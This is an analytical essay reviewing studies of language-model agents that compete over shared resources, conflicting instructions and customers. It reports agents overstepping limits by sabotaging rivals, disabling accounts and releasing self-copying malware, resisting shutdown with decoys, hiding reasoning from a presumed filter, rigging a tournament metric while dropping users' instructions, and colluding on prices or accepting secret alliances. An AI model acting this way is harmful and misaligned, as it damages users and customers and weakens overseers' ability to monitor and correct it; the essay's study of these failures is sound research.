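The middle row best shows the effect of scarcity itself. Five agents could survive there if they saved fish early on, but only 2 of 40 groups did. The other groups could have failed without their agents becoming more selfish, because a group can recover from fishing badly for a month when fish are plentiful, but the same mistake causes an agent to starve when fish are scarce.

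### A race for computing power

Overusing the fishery harms every agent fairly soon, but with other resources an agent can gain from overuse whatever the others do. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents share a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed. The agents generated images, text, video, code and voice, and each did better work with more computing power. Every round, each agent asked for between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total requested, *T*, was above 20, the server multiplied every request by (20/*T*)².

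If all five agents ask for 4 teraflops, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, the total is 24, so that agent gets 8 × (20/24)² ≈ 5.6 and the others drop to 2.8. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2, but an agent that then cuts its request to 4 gets only 1.2. Under these rules, an agent always gets more computing power by asking for more. This is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. When every agent asks for the maximum, the server delivers 10 teraflops in total, half of what it could.

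The agents' prompts also told them to avoid triggering the cut. Huang and colleagues tried three versions: one that put the agent's own work first, one that put the shared limit first, and one that ranked neither first. The second and third reduced the overload, but none ended it. Some agents refused to ask for less and counted on others to do so, even though every agent received a report on the cuts after each round. The experiment was small, with five rounds and three repetitions per prompt. Still, a change of wording was unlikely to fully cancel an incentive that the server's rules created every round.

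### When cleverer agents overload the system

Agents can also overload a resource when overloading it earns them nothing. The standard model is the El Farol bar problem, in which a bar is pleasant only if not too many people go. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents play such a game with room for one or two. In each round, every agent decides, without talking to the others, whether to go. An agent earns a point for going when there is room or staying away when the bar is too full, and loses a point otherwise.

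Groups of larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 53.8 per cent for smaller models. Both did worse than they would have by choosing at random. If three agents compete for one place and each goes with probability 1/3, they overload it only 25.9 per cent of the time. Mori and Johnson attribute the difference to similar reasoning. All the agents see the same recent attendance, and if they all predict that few others will go, they all go and overload the system.

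The comparison has two weaknesses. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they did not hold everything else constant between the larger and smaller models. Also, the coin is set to protect the system, while the agents were told to earn points. With three agents and one place, if each rival goes with probability *p*, an agent wins with probability (1 − *p*)² by going and *p*² by staying. Self-interested agents that randomise therefore settle at *p* = 1/2, which overloads the place half the time. The smaller models' result is not far from that, but the larger models' result is harder to explain by the scoring alone.

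Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tried to separate the ingredients. Seven agents compete for between one and six places under the same scoring. Each has a very small language model that reads recent attendance as a string of digits and predicts the next one. Outside code turns the prediction into a probability that there will be room. Agents also have a disposition: "followers" tend to go when their model predicts room, and "anti-followers" tend to go when it doesn't. Johnson compared five groups:

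- agents that flip independent coins, weighted by the number of places divided by the number of agents;
- agents with identical models that adjust their dispositions by reinforcement learning;
- agents with different models and no learning;
- agents with different models and learning;
- agents with different models, learning, and a tendency to form groups with others of similar disposition.

When fewer than about half the agents could fit, the coin-flippers caused the least overload and the identical learners the most. With more room, the two sets of agents that combined different models with learning did best, with overload near zero. Forming groups reduced overload when places were scarce but increased it slightly when they were plentiful. In a version with fifteen agents, forming groups lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points when 40 per cent of them could fit, and raised it by 8.9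 points when 67 per cent could.

Group sizes partly explain this. The seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one agent on its own, and the members of a group tend to move together. Three agents arriving at once will exceed a capacity of two but not four. Without groups, all seven can herd together, which is worse. The possible variance in demand grows with the sum of the squares of the group sizes, which is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for the split and 7² = 49 for a single herd.

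Johnson also reports that demand from the grouped agents stayed at around three or four even when there was more room. A population that sends about half its members every time will overload a small resource and underuse a large one, so a crossover in the results near one half is unsurprising. This steady demand also makes the good results less impressive when the resource is plentiful. Coin-flippers competing for five places would overload them in about 36 per cent of rounds, but they would send an average of five agents rather than three or four.

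The most dramatic result came from the greatest shortage, with one place for seven agents. The grouped agents overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, against about 26 per cent for agents that decided by coin flip. The followers nevertheless won 84.2 per cent of the time, and Johnson describes them as profiting from the collective failure. But an agent wins an overloaded round by staying away, so most of the followers' wins must have come from holding back while others overloaded the resource, rather than from seizing it. An agent that never went would have won 91.5 per cent of the time.

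Johnson's practical advice is that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run identical cheap software, while seven cars sharing five chargers should have varied models that learn. The advice for two chargers needs care, because the cheap software works by using a coin whose odds somebody has set from the number of chargers and cars, which the other agents don't know. The "more intelligent" agents are also more varied and more adaptive, and their models have at most 410 million parameters and come from families such as GPT-2, released in 2019. The experiment therefore shows that adding learning and variety can make a shortage worse, but it provides much less evidence about agents that reason well.

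### The same sensible choice, many times over

Identical coin-flippers do well because their decisions are independent, so two of them choose differently half the time. Agents that reason identically from the same facts reach the same decision, which is why similar reasoning can be a problem.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect with two copies of one language model that had to collect eight coloured balls without communicating. A ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. The pair never finished when randomness in the models' output was switched off. Both chose the most obvious ball, collided, reasoned identically about the collision, and collided again. Naming one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the names didn't indicate which balls each should take. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked different balls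 seven times out of eight at the first step, but only half the time once two balls remained.

Asking each agent to predict what the other would do helped only somewhat. The agents' predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time when they had to choose the same ball, but only about 30 per cent of the time when they had to divide the balls.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a much larger collision. Agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote small background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,500.

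Retrying soon is a reasonable way for a single agent to get a job through, but it becomes destructive when every agent does it, even if none of them wishes the others harm. Anthropic also found agents behaving alike when nothing was scarce. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game together, 18 of 30 chose the same name for their code branch. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because their histories and underlying models will differ, but still to behave more alike than people would.

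One way to tell this kind of harm from hostility is to ask whether the agent would act the same way if it didn't know it had rivals. The queue agents probably would, since a busy queue is a reason to keep asking no matter who is filling it. The agents in Gathering would not, because firing a beam is pointless without a rival. (Agents also sabotaged each other in a separate Anthropic experiment, but their instructions conflicted.) The distinction matters for prevention because training agents to be kinder may stop them from attacking each other, but it won't stop large numbers of them from refreshing the same page.

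Behaving alike can also protect a resource, if the shared choice is the right one. In *Kant-Q* (2026), reinforcement learners that are not language models fished GovSim's lake and learned to all take the same catch. Each took 120 tons a year, the full sustainable amount. A comparison group whose members fished unequally averaged 113 tons and overused the lake in 16 per cent of individual monthly decisions. Identical behaviour works for fishing because every agent can take 10 tons a month, but one charger can't serve seven cars at once, so its users have to make different choices.

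### What talking, laws and quotas changed

When Piatti and colleagues stopped the agents in the original fishery from talking, the four best models overused the resource by 22 per cent more. Reminding agents that the stock would shrink if *everyone* took more than the sustainable amount lengthened survival by an average of four months. This fits the view that many failures came from poor foresight, since the reminder gave the agents a calculation but no new motive.

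Groups were less able to maintain restraint when one agent had a selfish motive. Piatti and colleagues gave groups of GPT-4o agents three months to reach an understanding, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. Survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5 of 15. In at least one run, the others talked the newcomer into taking less.

Agents that cannot talk can still divide work if they have a rule for doing so. Yuan and colleagues had each agent read the shared scene, work out a division of labour for the whole team, and do the part assigned to its public role. In a version of GovSim without communication, these agents had a total catch of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

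Rehm also let the agents go beyond discussion by writing laws as short computer programs, testing them and voting on them. The simulation enforced whatever passed. In the plentiful lake, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5 to 75.0 per cent. That is nine more runs out of 40, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. The number of such runs did not change in the tight lake and rose by one in the hopeless lake.

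The agents readily proposed catch quotas, which made up 46.6 per cent of their bills, and about a third of these passed. But when the lake can't feed five agents, a quota only divides the shortage among them, and the group needs either fewer members or outside supplies. Bills to expel a named agent were common, but only 1.6 per cent passed. In a controlled test with one fixed law, agents approved an expulsion 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview did not name anyone.

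Two changes each raised survival in the hopeless lake from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. When the models reasoned at greater length before proposing and voting, groups survived by expelling members. Groups given a stock of 100 units at the start survived almost entirely by sharing, and ten of the eleven successful ones kept all five agents. Both outcomes count equally as survival without starvation.

Agents that cooperate can also shut another agent out. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents A, B and C each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. They shared one processor that was cheap for only 20 hours, and none of them could afford the second stage at the later price. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. A promoted C in four of six trials. When promotion was free, A and C tended to finish both stages and B did not.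 One of A's stated reasons was closer to hostility than anything in the job queue: the move "introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me".

Yet if the agents had taken strict turns, none would have finished a job, whereas the alliance completed two. Three first stages use up 18 cheap hours, which leaves too little time for any second stage. An $80 fee for promoting another agent weakened the alliance and reduced the number of monopolies, but with the fee, A completed both stages and C only the first. A rule that makes access fairer can waste the resource if it ignores how long the jobs take.

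Huang and colleagues conclude that shared computing may need hard limits, because prompts did not stop the overuse. Capping each of the five agents at 4 teraflops would prevent overload on the study's 20-teraflop server, but it would leave capacity idle whenever one agent had little to do. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on protocols, which could adjust to changes in demand. It adds that the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the underlying model is to collaborate.

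## Agents given incompatible instructions

Two agents told to rewrite the same program in different languages cannot both succeed. No timetable or quota can resolve this conflict, whereas agents that overload a server can take turns. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangers in the company's own models, published an experiment on this kind of goal competition on 13 August 2026.

### Three rewrites of one program

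Anthropic gave three agents, all copies of the same Claude model, an ordinary programming task. Each had to move the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine, to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None knew at the start that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

The agents discovered one another when their changes clashed. All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's. The sabotage grew more aggressive over the following hours. Agents disabled their rivals' accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and released self-copying malware. Some disguised their code as another agent's.

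The headline of TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026) calls the agents paranoid, which fits their first inference better than their later ones. Suppose an agent starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that whoever is changing the program is hostile. Finding its version overwritten shouldn't raise that figure, because a colleague with different orders would overwrite it too. But suppose the agent retaliates, the rival hits back, and the agent then finds a disguised program shutting down its work. If a hostile party would do that half the time and an ordinary colleague once in a hundred, the suspicion should rise to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 per cent. The agent now has good evidence of hostility, but its own retaliation helped provoke that hostility. Three copies of one model are also likely to make the same first mistake at about the same time.

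### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

- **Force:** one agent locks the others out, usually by removing their access to the shared machine.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refuse to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree on a resolution, by standing down or by some other means.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict is still going on when the episode ends.

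Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in June 2026, describing it as its most capable model. It reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

The 98 per cent figure reflects only how episodes ended. A run counts as a truce even if the agents sabotaged each other for an hour before apologising, so the figure is not the share of peaceful episodes. Anthropic saw turf wars consistently in every model it tested.

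Many of the truces began when agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting orders and bore them no ill will. The agents apologized in commit messages, removed their malicious software, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," then admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

Anthropic suspects that the models differ in how consistently they consider what other agents want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating to carry out their instructions. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic did not test it by varying what the agents knew, for example by showing Sonnet 4.6 agents each other's instructions. If that stopped the fighting, the problem would be working out other agents' goals, and if it didn't, the agents would need a different remedy.

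### Winning first and making peace afterwards

The Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace with them. One Mythos Preview agent noted in its reasoning that it had full administrative control and could cut off the other two agents. It called this very aggressive and "potentially harmful to real colleagues", then weighed it against an endless contest that would leave the program unusable. The agent was considering force both to limit the damage and to win.

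Force becomes more tempting as an agent becomes more skilled. Suppose a finished program in its preferred language is worth 1 to each of three evenly matched agents. If they fight, and there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody ever wins, each can expect 0.6/3 = 0.2. A fair contest with a binding result would give each an expected 1/3, so evenly matched agents do better by bargaining. But an agent with an 80 per cent chance of locking the others out can expect 0.8 by striking first.

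The same calculation makes the later truces harder to explain. An agent that has locked out its rivals already has the full 1 and can only lose by letting them back in. Yet in some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 episodes, the agents reversed a lockout and settled on a truce. An agent that cared only about its own task would do this only if it expected its rivals to break back in.

Anthropic also suggests that an agent needs the judgement to stop and defer to a person, or to resolve the conflict in some other way, when its orders are ambiguous. This fits these cases better than its other suggestion. The Mythos agents seem to have had that judgement but often used it late. In a working business, the delay would matter because more capable agents can take forceful action more quickly, and customers could lose service for an hour before the agents reached a truce.

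### A tournament to choose the winner

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament, agreeing to measure how well the program performed in each language and keep it in the winning one. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, expected to win and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust, and one reasoning trace contains a warning against being caught "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

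The title of one commentary, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), sums up the objection. Part of the loss was unavoidable because the shared program could end up in only one language. Any settlement would leave at least two of the three instructions unmet, and an endless fight would have left all of them unmet. The agents' mistake was deciding for themselves which instructions to drop.

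The agents also decided on grounds that no user had given them. A company might want TypeScript because its staff can read and repair it, which a speed test doesn't measure. Someone at the company could have settled the question in a minute, and in other truces the agents did ask for a person. Anthropic counts both kinds of settlement as truces, although people get to decide only when the agents ask them.

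The tournament depended on the same social ability that Anthropic credits for peace. By predicting what its rivals would accept, the Rust agent could both end the fight and skew the result. Anthropic takes the episodes as a sign that autonomy can weaken oversight and corrigibility (an agent's willingness to let people correct or stop it).

### Wide permissions and missing comparisons

The experiment is good evidence that agents can attack each other without a survival drive. These agents were told to translate a program, and they attacked rivals because the rivals kept them from finishing, much as the coffee robot's owner kept it from getting the coffee. They may also have been imitating the many feuds and hackers in the human writing they learned from.

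But the results are also evidence against the idea that capable agents pursue their goals at any cost. Some agents gave up and refused to escalate. Others accepted defeat in a contest they could have ignored, or let rivals back in after beating them.

Security practitioners told TechRadar that the conflict was foreseeable because the agents had competing objectives and the means to act on them. The severity of the sabotage depended on the agents' permissions. No agent could have locked another out if only humans had been able to change accounts on the shared machine. Even with tighter permissions, the three agents could have kept overwriting each other's versions of the shared program, because each had to replace it to do its job.

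Anthropic describes no control condition, which makes it hard to say what caused the fighting. Three comparisons would help:

- Agents with the same target language would show whether incompatible orders are necessary.
- Agents that knew about one another from the start would show how much of the hostility came from surprise.
- Groups with narrower permissions would show whether agents look for peace sooner when they can't win by force.

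Anthropic's game-building experiment is a rough substitute, because its agents, up to 80 in a group, had a common goal and a forum for discussion. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 coordinated badly there too. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but the changes often clashed and the agents then abandoned them. Anthropic reports wasted work but no sabotage. The absence of sabotage may be due to the common goal, the forum, or each agent's knowledge that it had colleagues.

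### A turf war that nobody planned

Anthropic says behaviour in real deployment inspired the experiment. The company does not say which case it means, but its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the model's tests published two months earlier, describes a likely candidate. Anthropic had Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems, and a fault in the surrounding software sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on the number of requests.

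Many of the agents shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, using decoys and disguised names. Some also wrongly believed that an automatic safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words and stopping them, so they decided to reason in a disguised vocabulary. Developers rely on that reasoning to check what a model is doing, so the conflict between the agents made them harder for people to supervise, although none of them had set out to escape supervision.

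This case is in some ways more worrying than the experiment, because nobody had given the agents incompatible instructions. They were solving mathematics problems, and one agent's correct answer did not make another's wrong. They shared a limited number of requests, so scarcity may have contributed. Still, agents may start fighting over little more than interference with each other's work that they don't understand.

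It was also the only instance that Anthropic found in its automatic monitoring, which covers most internal use of its models. The experiment cannot show whether that count is too high or too low, because Anthropic built the clash into every episode. The results indicate only what agents do after they clash.

The results are also limited because all three agents in an episode were copies of one model, and every model came from Anthropic, which also designed and scored the test. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated it. Copies may reach a truce more easily because they reason alike, but similar reasoning can also lead to conflict. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which ruined their total earnings. Agents from different developers might misunderstand each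 other more often, or one might give way sooner.

The agents may also have suspected that they were being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that possibility. In the company's general safety tests, researchers altered the model's internal workings to weaken the suspicion, and its behaviour did not change dramatically. That is reassuring, but they did not try this in the turf war.

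### Whether more capable agents are more peaceable

The newer and more capable models were more likely to make peace in the end. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, while the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 seldom did. But early on, the Mythos models were good at locking out their rivals and often did so first. Anthropic concludes that the ability to make peace is independent of other capabilities. The outcomes suggest that they are linked, but the models also differ in their training, so capability may not explain the difference.

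Mythos 5's conduct elsewhere makes it seem less likely that its record of truces reflects a general disposition. The system card rates it as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in overall behaviour and slightly behind Mythos Preview, though it is more capable than either. It takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does. In a separate review of security incidents, Anthropic was most concerned by one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic blamed recklessness in "the narrow pursuit of a task", which also fairly describes how the turf wars began.

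The difference may be that rivals in the turf war could explain themselves and could undo an agent's work until it reached an agreement with them. The people who would have installed the malicious package could do neither. If so, a model can be good at making peace with agents that resist it and still be dangerous to people who don't know it is there.

Training is another possible explanation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson expects more aggressive reinforcement learning to make agents overeager, so that small mistakes in their instructions could lead to surprising conflicts even between agents meant to cooperate. He cites a case in which Claude models lied and threatened rivals in a business simulation. Anthropic traced this partly to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents, and the behaviour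 disappeared from Opus 4.8 when the company left that training out.

Such training addresses a real weakness, because an agent that yields too easily can be exploited. But Anderson worries that it may also tie agents more tightly to their current goal and make them harder to correct. A Rust agent trained never to yield would be safe from a rival's tricks, but it would also be less likely to accept a truce.

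The effect of greater capability also varied in the DeepMind games. The newest evidence from Claude models fits that pattern. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, set a record in a simulated vending business while breaking truces with its competitors.

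## Agents competing for customers

A truce between competing shops may be a promise not to undercut each other, which makes customers pay more, whereas a truce between agents rewriting the same program ends a pointless fight. Opus 5's record result in the vending simulation is therefore hard to judge. It broke truces with its competitors, and if those truces had kept prices up, customers gained. The conduct of Claude models in the earlier simulation, where they lied and threatened rivals, is easier to condemn.

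Businesses can fail their customers if they stop competing and all charge more, or if they compete by deceiving people. Language-model agents have done both in experiments, even when nobody told them to collude or lie.

### Why rivals cut their prices

In the Bertrand game, the simplest model of price competition, sellers of the same product set their prices at the same time, and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. Suppose two shops each buy drinks for 10 a case, and 100 customers each want one case and will pay up to 20. If the shops charge the same price, they split the customers evenly.

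| Price both shops charge | Profit of each shop | Profit of a shop that cuts its price by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 900 |
| 16 | 300 | 500 |
| 13 | 150 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 | 50 | 0 |

At any price above 12, a shop earns more by undercutting its rival. The rival can work this out too, so the price falls to 12. If the shops can change their prices by as little as a penny, the price falls to 10.02. Two sellers are enough to wipe out almost all the profit, which is why economists expect competition to push prices towards cost.

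The shops face a prisoner's dilemma, but customers benefit when the shops fail to cooperate. If the shops agree not to undercut each other, customers pay 20 for a case instead of about 10.

Repetition can sustain such an agreement, as it can with hoarding. Suppose *n* shops equally share the profit of 1,000 that the market yields each round at a price of 20, and any price cut sets off a price war that ends all profit. If each round is followed by another with probability *p*, a shop that never undercuts earns 1,000/(*n*(1 − *p*)) in total on average. A shop that undercuts slightly earns almost 1,000 once and then nothing. Never undercutting therefore earns more if *p* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 1/2 for two shops, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight.

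More sellers make collusion harder, and laboratory experiments confirm this, as Lee notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). But a shop that changes its prices daily is almost certain to compete with the same rivals again tomorrow, so in theory even eight sellers could keep prices high. Their practical problem is settling on a price without discussing it, because antitrust law generally treats high prices as collusion only if the sellers agreed on them. When sellers keep prices high without communicating, economists call it tacit collusion.

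### Programs that stopped undercutting

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed that fairly simple programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates from experience how much each action will earn. If one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both then went back to the high price.

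Other economists have argued that such prices can arise simply because the programs experimented too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. There was also a practical reason not to worry much, since Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit the trained programs.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on GPT-4, an already trained language model, run rival firms for 300 rounds. Buyers favoured the cheaper product but did not all switch to it, so even the competitive price was somewhat above cost. After each round, the agents saw both prices and their own sales and profit, and wrote notes to themselves for the next round. They could communicate with each other only through their prices. Nobody told them how demand worked, that the rival was a program, or that they should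 avoid a price war.

Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the agents' instructions 21 times each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first then warned the agent not to undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were higher with the first, where the two firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first version also knew that lower prices sell more, so the second version only changed what they paid attention to.

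The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in their notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. Notes about avoiding price wars can therefore raise prices, but they made up under 0.3 per cent of the sentences, so they are probably only part of the explanation.

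An agent that colludes after being told to maximise profit is doing its job, and most shopkeepers would give it that instruction. This kind of collusion doesn't require misalignment between an agent and its owner, because the owner gains and the customers lose. It is unclear whether owners could prevent it by adding a sentence to the prompt. In a related market experiment that Lee describes, telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report.

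### Price floors by the third round

In Anthropic's 2026 pricing game, between three and eight agents sold a product with a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In runs where they had a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

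Anthropic then removed all direct channels, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic regards this as collusion too, but matching prices alone do not show it. In the drinks example, both shops also charge the same price, 10.02, when competition works perfectly. Showing collusion would require knowing how far above 10 the agents' prices settled, which Anthropic does not report.

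The private channel provides better evidence because the agents wrote down what they were doing. This evidence also weakens the objection that only two or three sellers can collude, though Anthropic does not say whether eight agents colluded as readily as three.

### When the sellers run different models

Lee did measure price levels, in a market of four sellers that could not communicate. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.33 and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05. Lee used the cheapest current models from four companies, set to reason as little as possible, and tested eleven combinations of them in 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table shows six of these combinations, and its second column gives the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured.

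| Sellers | Share of the gap captured | Average price | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT agents made poor profits because they priced too high, not because they competed. Their prices usually rose so far that many customers stopped buying. A regulator who looked only at profits would see no sign of collusion, even though customers paid more than a monopolist would charge.

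Most earlier experiments used copies of a single model, which might be unusually good at predicting one another. If that were the main cause of high prices, mixing models should lower them. On average, mixed markets captured 31 per cent of the gap and uniform ones 40 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed high when the two firms used different agents. Mixing did lower prices in Lee's market with one of each model, but sellers in the market that combined Gemini and Claude captured more of the gap than sellers in the all-Gemini or all-Claude markets. Which models the sellers use therefore matters more than whether they all use the same one.

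Whether the agents kept prices high deliberately is less clear. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, a fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50, which leaves the others with 0.08 each. Fear of retaliation is supposed to prevent this. Yet after the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents cut their own prices only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents 18 per cent. In mixed markets, the DeepSeek agents took advantage of this by charging slightly less and earned the most.

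Much of the pattern looks like habit. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price, and they usually stopped cutting well before they reached the competitive level. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the price never moved from 3.00. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have made by competing, while the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

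The available evidence suggests that better models would not lead to lower prices. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. An agent that reasons well can see the gain from undercutting its competitors, but it can also see the price war that may follow.

### Plans to collude, and what came of them

Two other 2026 studies tested how readily agents form secret alliances. Both distinguished agents' willingness to collude from their ability to benefit from it, though neither involved prices.

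Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents a secret advantage in one of two games. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about their cards and challenge each other's claims. In Cleanup, they gather apples and have to keep a shared river clean. The advantage was either a private channel with one other player or strategic hints that only the two of them could see. The researchers told the agents that the advantage was unfair to everyone else and did not penalize them for refusing it.

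Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused, but they often accepted when the offer described the same tools neutrally. Claude then took the channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time, while Qwen took the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent. Four newer models also accepted under the neutral wording. The neutral offer is probably the more realistic test, because a person arranging a cartel has no reason to call it unfair.

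The results also bear on whether agents collude only because they are told to win. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still always took the channel. The eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accepted exactly as often as before.

These alliances also needed the chosen partner's agreement, so many never formed. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97 per cent of cases, but Claude always declined. Only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

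The alliances that did form helped their members. Zeng and Rudzicz gave four small models the channel in Liar's Bar. Partners often promised not to challenge each other, and the rate at which they challenged claims fell from 97.6 to 30.7 per cent. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker link between what agents said and what they did. The agents were supposed to cooperate as a team, for example by dividing up software tasks. Two randomly chosen members got a private channel, with no hint that they should use it against the others. A language model rated the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. A separate measure, based on the agents' choices, showed whether the pair did better than the rest of the team. The table compares these pairs with pairs told to maximise their own joint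 score.

| Change after adding the channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's score |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

A gain in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence, because if the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to gain or lose, at least 11 would gain about a third of the time. Across all the models, Nakamura and colleagues found that the channel reliably raised the collusion rating, by about half a point, but did not detectably increase the pair's advantage. They call this "collusion on paper", meaning that agents plan in text to collude but often choose non-collusive actions. They don't express this gap as a percentage of plans that failed.

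Some of the talk may also have been innocent. In a sample message from a pair that had not been told to collude, one agent suggests that they avoid duplicate work and cover more ground, as any good colleague might. However, GPT-4.1 mini did gain a significant advantage from the channel in a longer test of 50 paired runs. Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they chose that model after it stood out in the first test.

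The two studies' results may differ because some alliances are easier to carry out than others. A card player only has to let a partner's bluff pass, but two members of a work team have to get the best tasks before their colleagues do, without both choosing the same one. Keeping prices high is more like the card game, since a seller only has to leave its price alone. If so, the failed plans in the work teams give little reason to expect that sellers would also fail to work together.

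### Winning customers by misleading them

Sellers that do compete can win customers with a better pitch as well as a lower price. In the drinks example, a shop has little room to cut its price below 10.02, but it can still claim that its drink is healthier. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models on what wins over an audience. Moloch is a name some writers use for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

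The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, separately on three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The training had four steps.

1. The model read a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote two competing messages about it.
2. Twenty simulated customers, voters or users, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, commented on the messages and chose one.
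3. The model trained on the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. The losing message was discarded.
4. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou then had the trained models compete against their untrained versions on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for false claims. The table shows the results for the second version. In the sales job, "deceptive" means misrepresenting the product, and in the other two jobs it means disinformation.

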